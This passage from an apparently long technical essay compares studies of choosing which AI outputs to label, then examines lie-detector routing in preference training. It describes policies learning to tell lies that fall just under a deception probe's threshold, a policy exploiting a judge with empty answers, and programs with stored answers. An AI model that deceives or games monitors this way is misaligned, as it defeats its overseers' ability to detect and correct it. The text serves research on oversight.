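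That rule was double Thompson sampling. It picks a head at random and takes the answer that this head scores highest, then repeats this with other heads until it finds a different answer. Both answers therefore have some chance of being the best. The maximum-variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this rule uses labels to resolve doubts about answers whether or not those answers might be good.

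In 2026 Asghari and colleagues nevertheless used maximum variance, this time while training the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They do not explain the change. Maximum variance may have worked here because the candidates came from an improving policy, so poor answers became rarer and fewer labels were wasted on them.

The labels in this experiment came from a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, not directly from people. The same reward model also judged how often the trained policy's answers beat the original model's. Its simulated choices exactly followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which the smaller reward model also assumes, so learning from them was probably somewhat easier than learning from people.

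The tenfold saving, fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000, is relative to an offline method that uses comparisons of only the starting policy's outputs and trains the policy only after the reward model is finished. The information-directed method updates the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. The offline method is a weak baseline for the same reason that collecting every label at the start failed in the 2017 Atari experiments.

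Between the two, Asghari and colleagues ran an online method that updates just as often but compares two of the 16 outputs at random. Moving from offline to online, which brings fresh outputs and frequent updates, raised the win rate, and choosing high-variance pairs instead of random ones raised it further. The tenfold saving therefore should not be credited entirely to the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot the results as curves and do not state how much of the saving each step explains.

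The online step also changes the training method. The policy learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 outputs as well as from the labelled pair, and the method adds a small positive constant, an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. Without the nudge, the online method's performance collapsed partway through training. A lower learning rate prevented the collapse but also limited the gains.

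The claim of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^−b

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. They then projected that a million information-directed labels would match a billion offline ones. A billion is 5,000 times the number of labels in the offline experiment, and a small error in the fitted exponent b would change the projected saving by a large factor.

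### Large differences and near-ties

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) favour pairs in which one output is probably much better than the other, instead of choosing pairs by disagreement. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each wrote an answer, an epistemic neural network predicted the quality of each answer, and a selection rule chose two for an AI judge to score. They used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

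Two proposed rules choose which pair of answers to label. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws one set of plausible rewards and takes the highest-scoring answer, then draws another set and takes the lowest-scoring answer. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest gap between the top of one answer's confidence interval and the bottom of the other's. The table shows improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy results are averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward model results come from one.

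| How the pair was chosen | Policy after DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which answer is better | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's answer against a 0.6-billion one's, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

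With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs. The claim of comparable results from one sixth of the data is based on this comparison. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match a full dataset collected without active selection.

The last row of the table complicates the claim, because the best policy came from simply assuming that a large model's answer beats a small one's, which takes no labels. Melikidze and colleagues point out that most of this method's lead came from one benchmark, that it produced a poor reward model and that it did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. Still, much of the labels' benefit to DPO seems to have come from pairing answers that clearly differ in quality, and pairing a large model's answers with a small one's can provide that difference without labels.

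Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, did worse here than choosing pairs at random. It tends to select two good answers, and DPO learns little from comparing them. At the start of DPO training, every labelled pair has the same weight. If the better output wins the comparison with probability p, the average push towards it is proportional to 2p − 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, outputs whose true rewards differ by 0.2 have p = 0.55, so 2p − 1 is 0.10. For a difference of 3, p is 0.953 and 2p − 1 is 0.91, which makes the average push about nine times as strong.

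For a reward model, by contrast, labeling the near-tie teaches more. The information a label gives about the reward difference is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the near-tie and 0.045 for the clear difference. This contrast may explain why the uncertainty rule did clearly worse than random pairs for DPO but not for reward models. Its small lead for reward models was just within the range that Melikidze and colleagues attribute to chance. The contrast does not explain why their large-difference rules also produced better reward models than random pairs did.

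Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the case for near-ties. They want a reward model that puts every pair in the right order with as few labels as possible. For each pair, they calculate

remaining uncertainty = D − |estimated reward difference|

where D is half the width of the confidence interval around the estimate. A positive value means that the interval still includes zero, so the order is in doubt, and the next label goes to the pair with the highest value. If one pair has an estimated difference of 3 ± 1 and another has 0.2 ± 0.5, the scores are −2 and 0.3. A rule that looked only at the width of the interval would choose the first pair, whose order is already clear.

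The new rule can need far fewer labels than a rule that reduces the widest interval. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model has d independent parameters, each of which determines the order of one pair. All the true differences are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the widest-interval rule needs d/ε² labels, because it keeps labelling every pair until the hardest one is settled. The new rule needs d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the new rule needs 200 labels instead of 10,000.

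Zhao and Jun tested the rule on human comparisons of chatbot answers from an Anthropic dataset, training only a final layer on top of a frozen language model. A standard method that reduces overall parameter uncertainty did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. Their rule, which combines the two signals, was more accurate than either method or random selection. It was also better on average at choosing the best of eight answers, although some differences were within the margin of error.

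They did not train a policy, so they leave open how a better reward model of this kind would affect one. Getting near-ties right may matter less than their objective implies, because a policy that chooses the slightly worse of two nearly equal outputs does only slightly worse. Confident mistakes do more harm, and the rule does not select them for labeling. If the reward model scores a program with stored answers 4 points above an honest attempt, with D = 1, the remaining uncertainty is 1 − 4 = −3 and the pair gets no label. The guarantee rules out such mistakes only by assuming that some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the experts' preferences exactly. If the reward model is linear and the true relationship is curved, the whole interval can lie on the wrong side of zero.

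### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, where every pair comes from the current policy. The study used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several automated judges, from a small reward model to GPT-5. For each combination, the two methods had the same starting policy, judge and number of labels, and each ran with three random seeds. The design resembles a swap test, except that it has no separate screen, because a judge labels every pair the policy trains on.

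The active rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's outputs have the highest entropy, meaning the policy spreads its probability over many different answers. Among the outputs to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which measures how much more likely an output is under the DPO-trained policy than under the reference model.

Active selection had no consistent advantage. When GPT-5 labelled and judged the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs, the model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time with random pairs and 49.0% with active selection. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with active selection. With a strong open reward model as the judge, it reached about 61% with either method.

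Active selection also took 20.2 times as long, with each cycle of selection and training lasting 181 seconds instead of 9. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify, and they are right when labels come from an automated judge. For a developer who pays $20 a label, three more minutes on one GPU would add little to the cost if the selection worked.

Active selection helped most clearly when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness. With random pairs, the model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, it rose by 0.1 points under the first judge and fell by 0.4 under the second. Results varied widely between runs. The 9.6-point drop has a standard deviation of 16 points over three seeds, about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce.

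Active selection did not give the same protection in other combinations. On a general instruction-following dataset, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with one judge under both active selection and random pairs. With a different judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs. Active selection may make collapse less likely in some settings, but three seeds are too few to establish how often.

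The policies were exploiting errors in the judge, as one of the collapses shows. As Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness, its average answer shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps. From step 500 on, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the judge accepted them as harmless and preferred the policy to its starting version more than 70% of the time. More labels from that judge could not have corrected the error, but a different choice of pairs might have kept the policy from learning to exploit it.

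### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Source of labels | Candidate outputs | Pairs preferred | Better than random pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated human choices | Current policy | Heads disagree most | Yes, by an unstated amount |
| Melikidze and colleagues | AI judge | 30 other models | Large predicted difference | Yes |
| Zhao and Jun | Recorded human choices | Recorded pairs | Near-ties still in doubt | Yes, for a reward model |
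| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Current policy | Large difference in implicit reward | Not consistently |

The disagreement comes partly from different baselines. Google DeepMind's tenfold saving is relative to labeling the starting policy's outputs, whereas the random pairs that Oh and colleagues use already come from the current policy. Their negative result therefore conflicts only with the share of the saving that comes from choosing pairs, which Google DeepMind does not report.

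How the labels are used probably matters more. Asghari and colleagues use them to train a reward model, so a label that reduces the reward model's uncertainty can improve the policy even if the labelled pair is a poor example to imitate. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair. This difference would explain why selecting for uncertainty helped in Asghari and colleagues' experiment but hurt in Melikidze and colleagues' DPO experiments.

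Two of the studies select outputs with large differences in estimated quality, yet they reach opposite results. The 30 models in ActiveUltraFeedback vary greatly in size and ability, so a rule can find a good answer and a bad one to almost any prompt. Outputs from a single policy are more alike, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them. The studies also estimate quality differently. Melikidze and colleagues use a separate network that learns from the judge's labels, while Oh and colleagues use the policy's own implicit reward. A large difference in implicit reward shows that training has already made one output more likely relative to the other, but the two may not differ much in quality.

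Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so their result is not evidence against active rules in general. But none of the four studies had people label outputs during training, and none counted accepted errors. They measured how quickly a model learns ordinary preferences, and a rule could speed up that learning without ever selecting an output that the policy is exploiting. A developer with a reward model to train could reasonably choose most of the 300 outputs by disagreement and the rest at random. A random 100 would include about six of the 600 programs with stored answers.

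### When the policy supplies its own answer key

Confidence is even less reliable when it also determines the reward, as in the majority-vote training that Wang and colleagues study. If most of the policy's attempts at a problem reach the same wrong answer, training rewards that answer and makes it more likely, so the next majority is larger. In their experiments, the share of majority answers that were correct kept falling before performance collapsed. When they used the true answers to remove every wrong majority answer from training, performance stayed stable, which is good evidence that rewarding wrong answers caused the collapse.

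The obvious rule is to buy true answers for the problems on which the attempts disagree most. Wang and colleagues instead ask how much a true answer would change the next update. Let A be the list of advantages that the attempts get under the true answer, and Ã the list under the majority answer. The corrective advantage gap is

gap = √( (A_1 − Ã_1)² + … + (A_G − Ã_G)² )

where G is the number of attempts. The table applies the formula to three problems with eight attempts each, using the standard version of GRPO. The majority answer is wrong in all three.

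| The eight attempts | Entropy of the answers, in bits | Gap | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 share a wrong answer, 1 is right, 5 have other answers, all different | 2.75 | 4.41 | −0.22 |
| 5 share a wrong answer, 2 are right, 1 has another answer | 1.30 | 5.28 | −0.75 |
| 7 share a wrong answer, 1 is right | 0.54 | 5.66 | −1.00 |

Entropy and the gap rank the problems in opposite orders. In the last row, the single correct attempt has an advantage of −2.65 under the majority answer and +2.65 under the true one. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the updates from these two answers, so at −1 the majority answer moves the policy in exactly the wrong direction. If the attempts' gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another, alignment equals 1 − gap²/(2G). For other gradients, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound that loosens as the gradients become more uneven.

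The last problem ranks first partly because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the gaps would be 1.70, 2.42 and 1.87, and the second problem would come first. If all eight attempts shared a wrong answer, the gap would be zero, because every advantage is zero under either key. The criterion therefore measures how much a label would change the next update, not how wrong the policy is.

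Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the developer cannot use it directly to decide which answers to buy. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it in five steps:

1. A small classifier estimates whether each majority answer is right, using the policy's internal activity, the lengths of its attempts and the distribution of their answers.
2. The quarter of problems with the most reliable majority answers keep those answers as keys. Their advantages shrink in proportion to the estimated reliability. (For the smallest model, only a tenth of problems keep their keys.)
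3. For the other problems, a second classifier predicts how many of the minority attempts are right, which determines the gap.
4. The developer buys true answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of all problems, and drops the remaining 55% from the update.
5. The purchased answers provide new training data for both classifiers.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

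| True answers bought | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, highest entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, least probable attempts | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20%, largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Training with a random fifth of the answers worked no better overall than training with none, and choosing them by entropy or probability instead made little difference. CARE came within about one point of full labelling for the smallest and largest models and within four for the middle one. With 40% of the answers, it matched full labelling on the smallest model. In one comparison, training with CARE took about 8% longer in total than training with random selection.

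CARE did better than buying the answers with the largest true gaps, even though it only estimates those gaps. This is probably because the other methods train on all the remaining majority answers, including the wrong ones, while CARE discards most of those majority answers. Random, entropy-based and probability-based selection all improved when Wang and colleagues trained on the purchased answers alone. An unknown part of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding answers, which makes comparing it with random selection a weaker swap test.

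Two other results support the selection criterion more directly. Replacing CARE's second classifier with random purchases reduced accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues restricted purchases under every rule to cases where the majority was wrong. Choosing by the true gap largely prevented the collapse, whereas choosing at random, by entropy or by probability did not. Finding wrong answers was therefore not enough, because some did much more damage than others.

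CARE never buys true answers for the problems it rates most reliable. If the first classifier is confident about a wrong majority answer, that answer stays in training and no purchased label corrects the classifier. Buying true answers for a few of those problems, chosen at random, would show how often this happens.

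## Sending experts the outputs a detector flags

A developer who worries about one kind of bad output can train a detector for it, send experts whatever it flags, and let cheap labellers judge the rest. The detector's true positive rate is the share of bad outputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good outputs it flags. Lowering the score needed for a flag increases both rates.

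Suspicion-based routing sends experts every output the detector flags and no others. This focuses expert time where errors are likely, but a bad output that cheap labellers like and the detector misses keeps its reward every time. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether a policy in training would find such outputs, using lies as the bad outputs.

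### A lie detector in the labelling step

Their procedure is called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector, or SOLiD:

1. Experts label a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a lie detector on those labels.
3. The detector scores both responses in each of the remaining pairs. Experts review the flagged responses and mark down the lies, while cheap labellers judge the unflagged ones and tend to prefer a convincing lie to the truth.
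4. The developer uses the resulting choices to train a policy, either directly with DPO or through a reward model and GRPO.

A developer who gives ordinary labellers an alarm that sounds when a response looks deceptive is in effect sending flagged outputs to experts, though the arrangement looks milder. The same person acts as a cheap labeller when the alarm is silent and as an expert when it sounds.

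The DolusChat dataset contains 65,000 invented conversations written by commercial language models. Each prompt gives an AI assistant several facts, at least one of them awkward, followed by a question related to the awkward one. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One response admits the incident, while the other denies it and mentions that usage is up by 12%. Cundy and Gleave count a response as deceptive if it directly contradicts the earlier conversation. They used 5% of the conversations to train the detector, 90% to train the policy and 5% for testing.

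The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It takes the list of numbers h that the middle layer of the network produces at the end of a response, and calculates

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where the weights w and the constant b come from the labelled examples. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe caught most lies with a false positive rate of only 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful responses. A probe trained on just 300 examples, which is one round of expert labels for the invented developer, caught 80% of lies with a false positive rate of 5%. It was not easy to fool by accident. One lie still scored above 0.999 when the researchers translated it into Russian or put it into verse, although another that they wrote specifically to get past the probe scored 0.07.

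### What the labels reward

Cundy and Gleave used no human labellers. They simulated the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, using rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave mistakenly give the second figure as 5%, which is correct for a reward difference of 3, the difference between the two kinds of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same rewards, gives 12%.

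These probabilities make it possible to work out what a policy would learn if it could not tell which lies the detector misses. With a true positive rate of t, lies win a share of

0.73 − 0.61 × t

of all comparisons. That is less than half whenever the detector catches more than about 38% of lies. Above that rate, a policy that could only learn how labellers treat lies on average should learn to tell the truth. Lying more often than that would suggest that the policy has learnt which lies get through.

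The table shows the share of comparisons in which a lie wins, calculated from the formula, alongside the behaviour of three policies that Cundy and Gleave examined closely on 100 test prompts.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Comparisons won by lies | Lies told by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the first row, the policy lied on nearly every prompt even though lies lost most of the comparisons. Almost all of its responses scored below the threshold the detector used in training. This avoidance was typical of GRPO with weaker detectors. Once the true positive rate fell below roughly 70–75%, the share of deceptive responses under GRPO jumped to more than 85%. Under DPO, the share rose gradually as the detector got weaker and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

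These runs are not a swap test, because a more sensitive detector also sends more responses to the experts, and Cundy and Gleave did not train a comparison policy on expert labels for randomly chosen responses. Still, the gap between 38% and 93% is hard to explain unless the policy adapted to the detector.

Many of the evading policy's lies scored well above truthful responses but below the threshold. A lower threshold would still have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. A developer who plots the scores in each round might therefore notice them clustering just below the threshold. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor that is not used for labelling.

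### Why GRPO found the gaps and DPO mostly did not

GRPO and DPO started from the same pairs and the same choices. Under GRPO, if one of the eight responses to a prompt is a lie that gets past the detector, the policy gets immediate feedback that that response did better than the others. DPO has only one stored pair per prompt, which makes it hard to separate the features that got a lie past the detector from everything else about that prompt and response. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the DPO policy learnt how often labellers preferred lies overall, but not how to tailor a lie to the detector.

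The experiments show how much honesty DPO preserved but not how much performance it may have sacrificed, so they don't establish that developers should use it. Comparisons that Cundy and Gleave cite consistently favour on-policy training for general performance, and DolusChat has no measure of how useful a truthful response is. A model that learns less from the labels would probably learn less about evasion too.

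During reinforcement learning, the detector affects the policy only through the labels used to train the reward model, because it does not score the policy's new responses. For the lies it misses to influence the policy, the reward model needs enough examples of them to recognise them. If the detector catches 60% of lies, about 23,400 of the 58,500 pairs used for preference learning contain an undetected lie. That number falls to 5,850 if it catches 90% and to 585 if it catches 99%.

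Cundy and Gleave measured this with a second, stronger reward model, trained on the actual rewards instead of noisy choices between responses. It nearly always recognised truthful responses. It recognised almost none of the undetected lies when the detector caught almost every lie, about 35% of them when the detector caught 88%, and about 55% when the detector caught 70%. As the detector's catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest improvement in the reward model could explain the whole jump.

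A threshold in the scoring may help to explain it. This reward model outputs an expected reward. If it gives a lie a probability p of being undetected, the lie's score is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which exceeds the truth's score of 1 only when p is above two thirds. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the score from 0.8 to 1.1, and lying becomes the better choice. The reward model can therefore improve steadily while the best policy changes all at once. GRPO also needs only some lies to cross the threshold, because it can make those lies more common and drop the others.

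The stronger reward model made evasion easier. In one comparison, Cundy and Gleave estimate that policies became honest once the detector's true positive rate reached about 75% with this model and about 60% with the ordinary one. Their main results put the ordinary model's threshold at 70–75%, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction is what the mechanism predicts. In this setting, a more accurate reward model also better captures what the cheap labellers fail to notice, which is awkward for developers, who normally want the most accurate model they can get.

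Hollinsworth and colleagues checked the same mechanism across many models. They measured the chance that a reward model scores a random undetected lie above a random honest response. The higher this chance was, the more undetected lies the final policy produced, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.87 across Llama models and 0.73 to 0.94 across Qwen models. With detectors that caught more lies, reward models were less likely to score undetected lies above honest responses.

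Lies that the detector misses can also affect the policy before reinforcement learning starts. In both studies, the policy first learns to imitate the responses labellers chose, which include undetected lies. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a detector that caught 70% of lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues found deceptive responses on 30% of test prompts originally, 47% after imitation and 74% after reinforcement learning. More than a third of the increase came before any reward model was used.

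Other work uses a monitor's score to penalise the model directly during reinforcement learning. The model can then learn to evade the monitor unless the KL penalty or the monitor-based penalty is strong enough.

### How much the KL penalty helped

Even when undetected lies score highest, the KL penalty can keep the policy from moving far towards them. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty illustrates how much the penalty's strength, β, matters. Suppose the reference model tells the truth 90% of the time and an undetected lie 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them at 1 and 2. The best policy then lies 23% of the time when β = 1, 45% when β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β = 0.1, the default in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

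The measured results follow the same pattern. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, around 90% of the policy's responses were undetected lies when the penalty β was below 0.05, and the share fell towards zero as β rose. Very weak penalties also ruined the writing, and at β = 0.001 every response followed a single template. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, the penalty's strength mattered much less, probably because the reward model had seen too few undetected lies to reward them reliably. For DPO, the penalty's strength made no significant difference.

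A strong KL penalty can make up for a mediocre detector if the reference model is honest. But Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models have been using ever lower values of β. A strong penalty also holds back useful changes, and DolusChat cannot measure that loss.

### Larger models

A larger model could make SOLiD work better because its internal activity separates truth from lies more clearly, which helps the detector. But a larger reward model may also learn the cheap labellers' weaknesses from fewer examples, which would make SOLiD work worse. Cundy and Gleave compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion.

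To compare model sizes fairly, they adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy ended at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from its reference model. Their main measure is the undetected deception rate, the share of all responses that are deceptive and missed by the detector. With detectors that caught 99% of the stored lies, this rate was 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one.

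A detector with a 99% true positive rate leaves 14% of responses as undetected lies for two reasons. First, the 99% refers to stored lies, while the 14% refers to responses that the trained policy wrote. Second, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested every policy against the same stricter threshold, flagging a response only if the probe put the probability of a lie above 99.9%. Some of the lies they count as undetected would have triggered the more sensitive detector used in training. The 14% also excludes lies that the stricter detector caught, so it is not the total share of lies.

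The downward trend with size was statistically robust for Llama at true positive rates of 80% and above. For Qwen, it was clear at 90% and 99% but not at 70% or below. The largest Llama model had only one run per setting.

Part of the trend comes from differences that existed before this training, when the smallest models gave deceptive responses about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Small models often make up facts that are not in the conversation, and the judge, GPT-4o, counts that as deception. In a regression, the reference model's undetected deception rate and the reward model's preference for undetected lies usually had effects of similar size on the final policy. At true positive rates up to 80%, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies, consistent with the pessimistic argument, but more honest reference models offset this. If developers started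 from a large model already inclined to lie, this offset might be absent. The regression is observational, though, and model size could affect all three quantities.

The two studies also judged lies differently, which limits how well their rates can be compared. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly told GPT-4o to count lies of omission. On the same responses from one trained policy, the 2025 instructions gave a deception rate of 57.5% and the new ones gave 74%. A human reviewed the 33 disagreements and agreed with the new instructions in 28 of them. The 2025 rates are therefore probably too low for policies that had learnt to leave out awkward facts. Even with the new judge, deception rose less steeply as detectors got weaker than it had in the 2025 study, though the training had also changed.

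### Removing the experts from the loop

Half of the responses in DolusChat are lies, so sending every flagged response to an expert would exceed the hypothetical developer's budget, which covers expert review of 3% of responses. A detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 48,600 of 120,000 responses, or about 40%.

A variant called SOLiD-Defer skips this review and gives every flagged response a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie. Experts label only the examples that train the detector. The two versions reward a response differently only when the detector flags a truthful one.

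In Cundy and Gleave's first test, SOLiD-Defer produced mostly honest policies when the detector caught 80–90% of lies, but deception increased again at higher rates. They suggest that the larger number of false positives at those rates gave the reward model extra information about the detector, but the evidence was weak because the increase at 95% came from one policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce the increase. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, both versions ended with roughly 10–20% undetected deception. SOLiD-Defer did about as well as the other version even when the detector flagged about half of all truthful responses.

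That last result probably depends a lot on the data, because every pair contains one truthful response and one lie. Suppose a detector flags half of the truthful responses and nearly all of the lies. In half of the pairs, both responses have a reward of −1 and each is equally likely to be preferred. In the other half, only the lie is flagged, and the truthful response is preferred 88% of the time. Overall, the labels still favor the truthful response in about 69% of pairs.

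Real preference data mostly compares two honest answers of different quality. If the detector wrongly flagged the better one, SOLiD-Defer would rank the worse answer higher 88% of the time, and the policy would learn to avoid whatever triggered the flag. Experts would correct this mistake in the standard version. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn, in a summary for developers, that the two versions match only while false positives are rare, although their test at a 50% false positive rate showed no difference.

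### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A developer may not have expert labels for the lies that matter and may have to train the detector on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on two alternatives to DolusChat: MASK, a set of 1,000 prompts that pressure a model to lie, and a collection of 612 simple true and false statements. The policies ended up about as honest as with the DolusChat probe, but only because the researchers lowered the threshold until the probe caught the same share of lies. The lower threshold also flagged many more truthful responses.

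The table applies their false positive rates to the invented developer's 10,000 outputs. It assumes that 300 programs come with a deceptive summary of how they work, and that the detector catches 90% of those. If the detector flags more than 300 outputs, the experts read a random 300 of them.

| Detector | False positive rate | Outputs flagged | Lies the experts see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on DolusChat | 0.3% | 299 | 270 |
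| Llama, trained on MASK | 3.7% | 629 | 129 |
| Llama, trained on simple statements | 14% | 1,628 | 50 |
| Qwen, trained on MASK (best case) | 43% | 4,441 | 18 |
| Qwen, trained on MASK (worst case) | 67% | 6,769 | 12 |
| None, 300 outputs at random | – | – | 9 |

The budget covers every output that a well-matched detector flags, but with the worst detector the developer does barely better than by choosing outputs at random. With the third detector, the experts would catch only 17% of the lies, even though it flags 90% of them. If the outputs they didn't read then went to cheap labellers who preferred lies, as in SOLiD, lies would win most comparisons, and a policy could learn that lying is rewarded without finding any gap in the detector.

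A probe's accuracy depends on which model wrote its training responses, as well as on their subject. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the model in training write its own truthful and deceptive responses to the DolusChat prompts. A probe trained on the original responses, which other models had written, wrongly flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful responses at high true positive rates. Training the probe on the model's own responses mostly fixed this. This implies retraining the detector as the model changes, which uses more expert labels.

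*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) also supports the warning. Gemma models were trained on half of a set of lie types to report whether they had lied in a given conversation. The chance that a random lie scored above a random truth rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the types seen in training, but stayed at 0.70–0.75 for the others, barely better than asking the model without any training. More varied training data did not close the gap. These detectors read text and answer a question, unlike the probes in SOLiD. Their labels were also uncertain, and a second check by another model changed about a quarter of them.

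Probes can do well on new material. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a probe caught 95–99% of a Llama model's deceptive responses in tests such as concealing insider trading, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats. The researchers still considered it insufficient as a robust defence. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends choosing a probe for each specific kind of deception instead of seeking a universal one. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) offers a partial remedy by keeping only a few of the main directions in which the model's activity varies. On three test datasets, this nearly matched probes trained on the test data itself. None of these results involves a policy trained on the detector's verdicts.

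### Lies that nobody asked for

The most worrying result for routing, reported in an appendix to the scaling study, is that the probe missed most of the lies the models told without being instructed to. To get lies in the model's own words, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually added an instruction to deceive the user, and the probe separated these lies from truthful responses almost perfectly. Some lies appeared without the instruction, 271 out of 2,979 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 122 out of 2,928 for the 70-billion one. At its normal threshold, the probe flagged only 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's.

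Hollinsworth and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The uninstructed lies were subtle, several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did, and some may be mislabelled. But their trained policies tended to produce the same kind of lie, one that works by omission or selective emphasis. If the detector caught 9% of such lies, the rewards in SOLiD would strongly favour lying, since the break-even detection rate is 38%. High detection rates on instructed lies are therefore weak evidence that a detector can oversee a policy that is learning to mislead.

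DolusChat is also an odd test for a probe, because the conversation always contains the fact that exposes the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect an AI judge that reads only the text to do better there. A probe should be most useful when the evidence is hidden from such a judge, and neither study tested that. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a modest KL divergence, twice the 0.075 reported for one published model's final training run, and they acknowledge that more aggressive training could raise it further. When they fixed β instead and let the divergence vary, the rates of undetected deception hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring.

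Both studies route the stored responses once, before reinforcement learning begins. A developer working in rounds would run the detector on the policy's new outputs in each one. The cheap labellers would then give favourable labels to the lies it missed, and the next reward model would learn from more undetected lies. The experts' labels would not help much in retraining the detector, because they would all be for outputs it had already flagged.

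Expert labels for a few unflagged outputs would supply the missing examples, but perhaps not early enough. With the best detector in the table, about 30 of the 9,701 unflagged outputs are lies, so experts who labelled 50 at random would probably find none. If the policy had learnt to evade the detector and 3,000 unflagged outputs were lies, they would find about 15 in a sample of the same size.

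## Random audits and the size of the penalty

Random audits can change what a policy learns even if they find few errors, provided that the penalty for each error found is large enough. They deter errors by making accepted errors lower the policy's reward on average.

Suppose that an accepted error earns a reward of U if nobody audits it and C if an expert catches it, while honest work earns T. If experts audit a random share a of outputs and always recognise an error, an error earns on average

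(1 − a) × U + a × C

This is less than the reward for honest work when

a > (U − T) / (U − C)

The right-hand side is the break-even audit probability, which is the gain from an undetected error divided by the loss from getting caught. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie, it is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or one third. If the reward for a detected lie were −5, it would be one seventh. For an audit rate of 3% to break even, that reward would have to be about −31.

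The reward for honesty is less obvious when the policy writes programs, because an honest attempt can still fail. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 and failing them earns 0. If honest attempts at a task pass with probability h, they earn h on average, and the break-even probability is (1 − h)/(1 − C). The table gives this probability for three kinds of task and three values of C.

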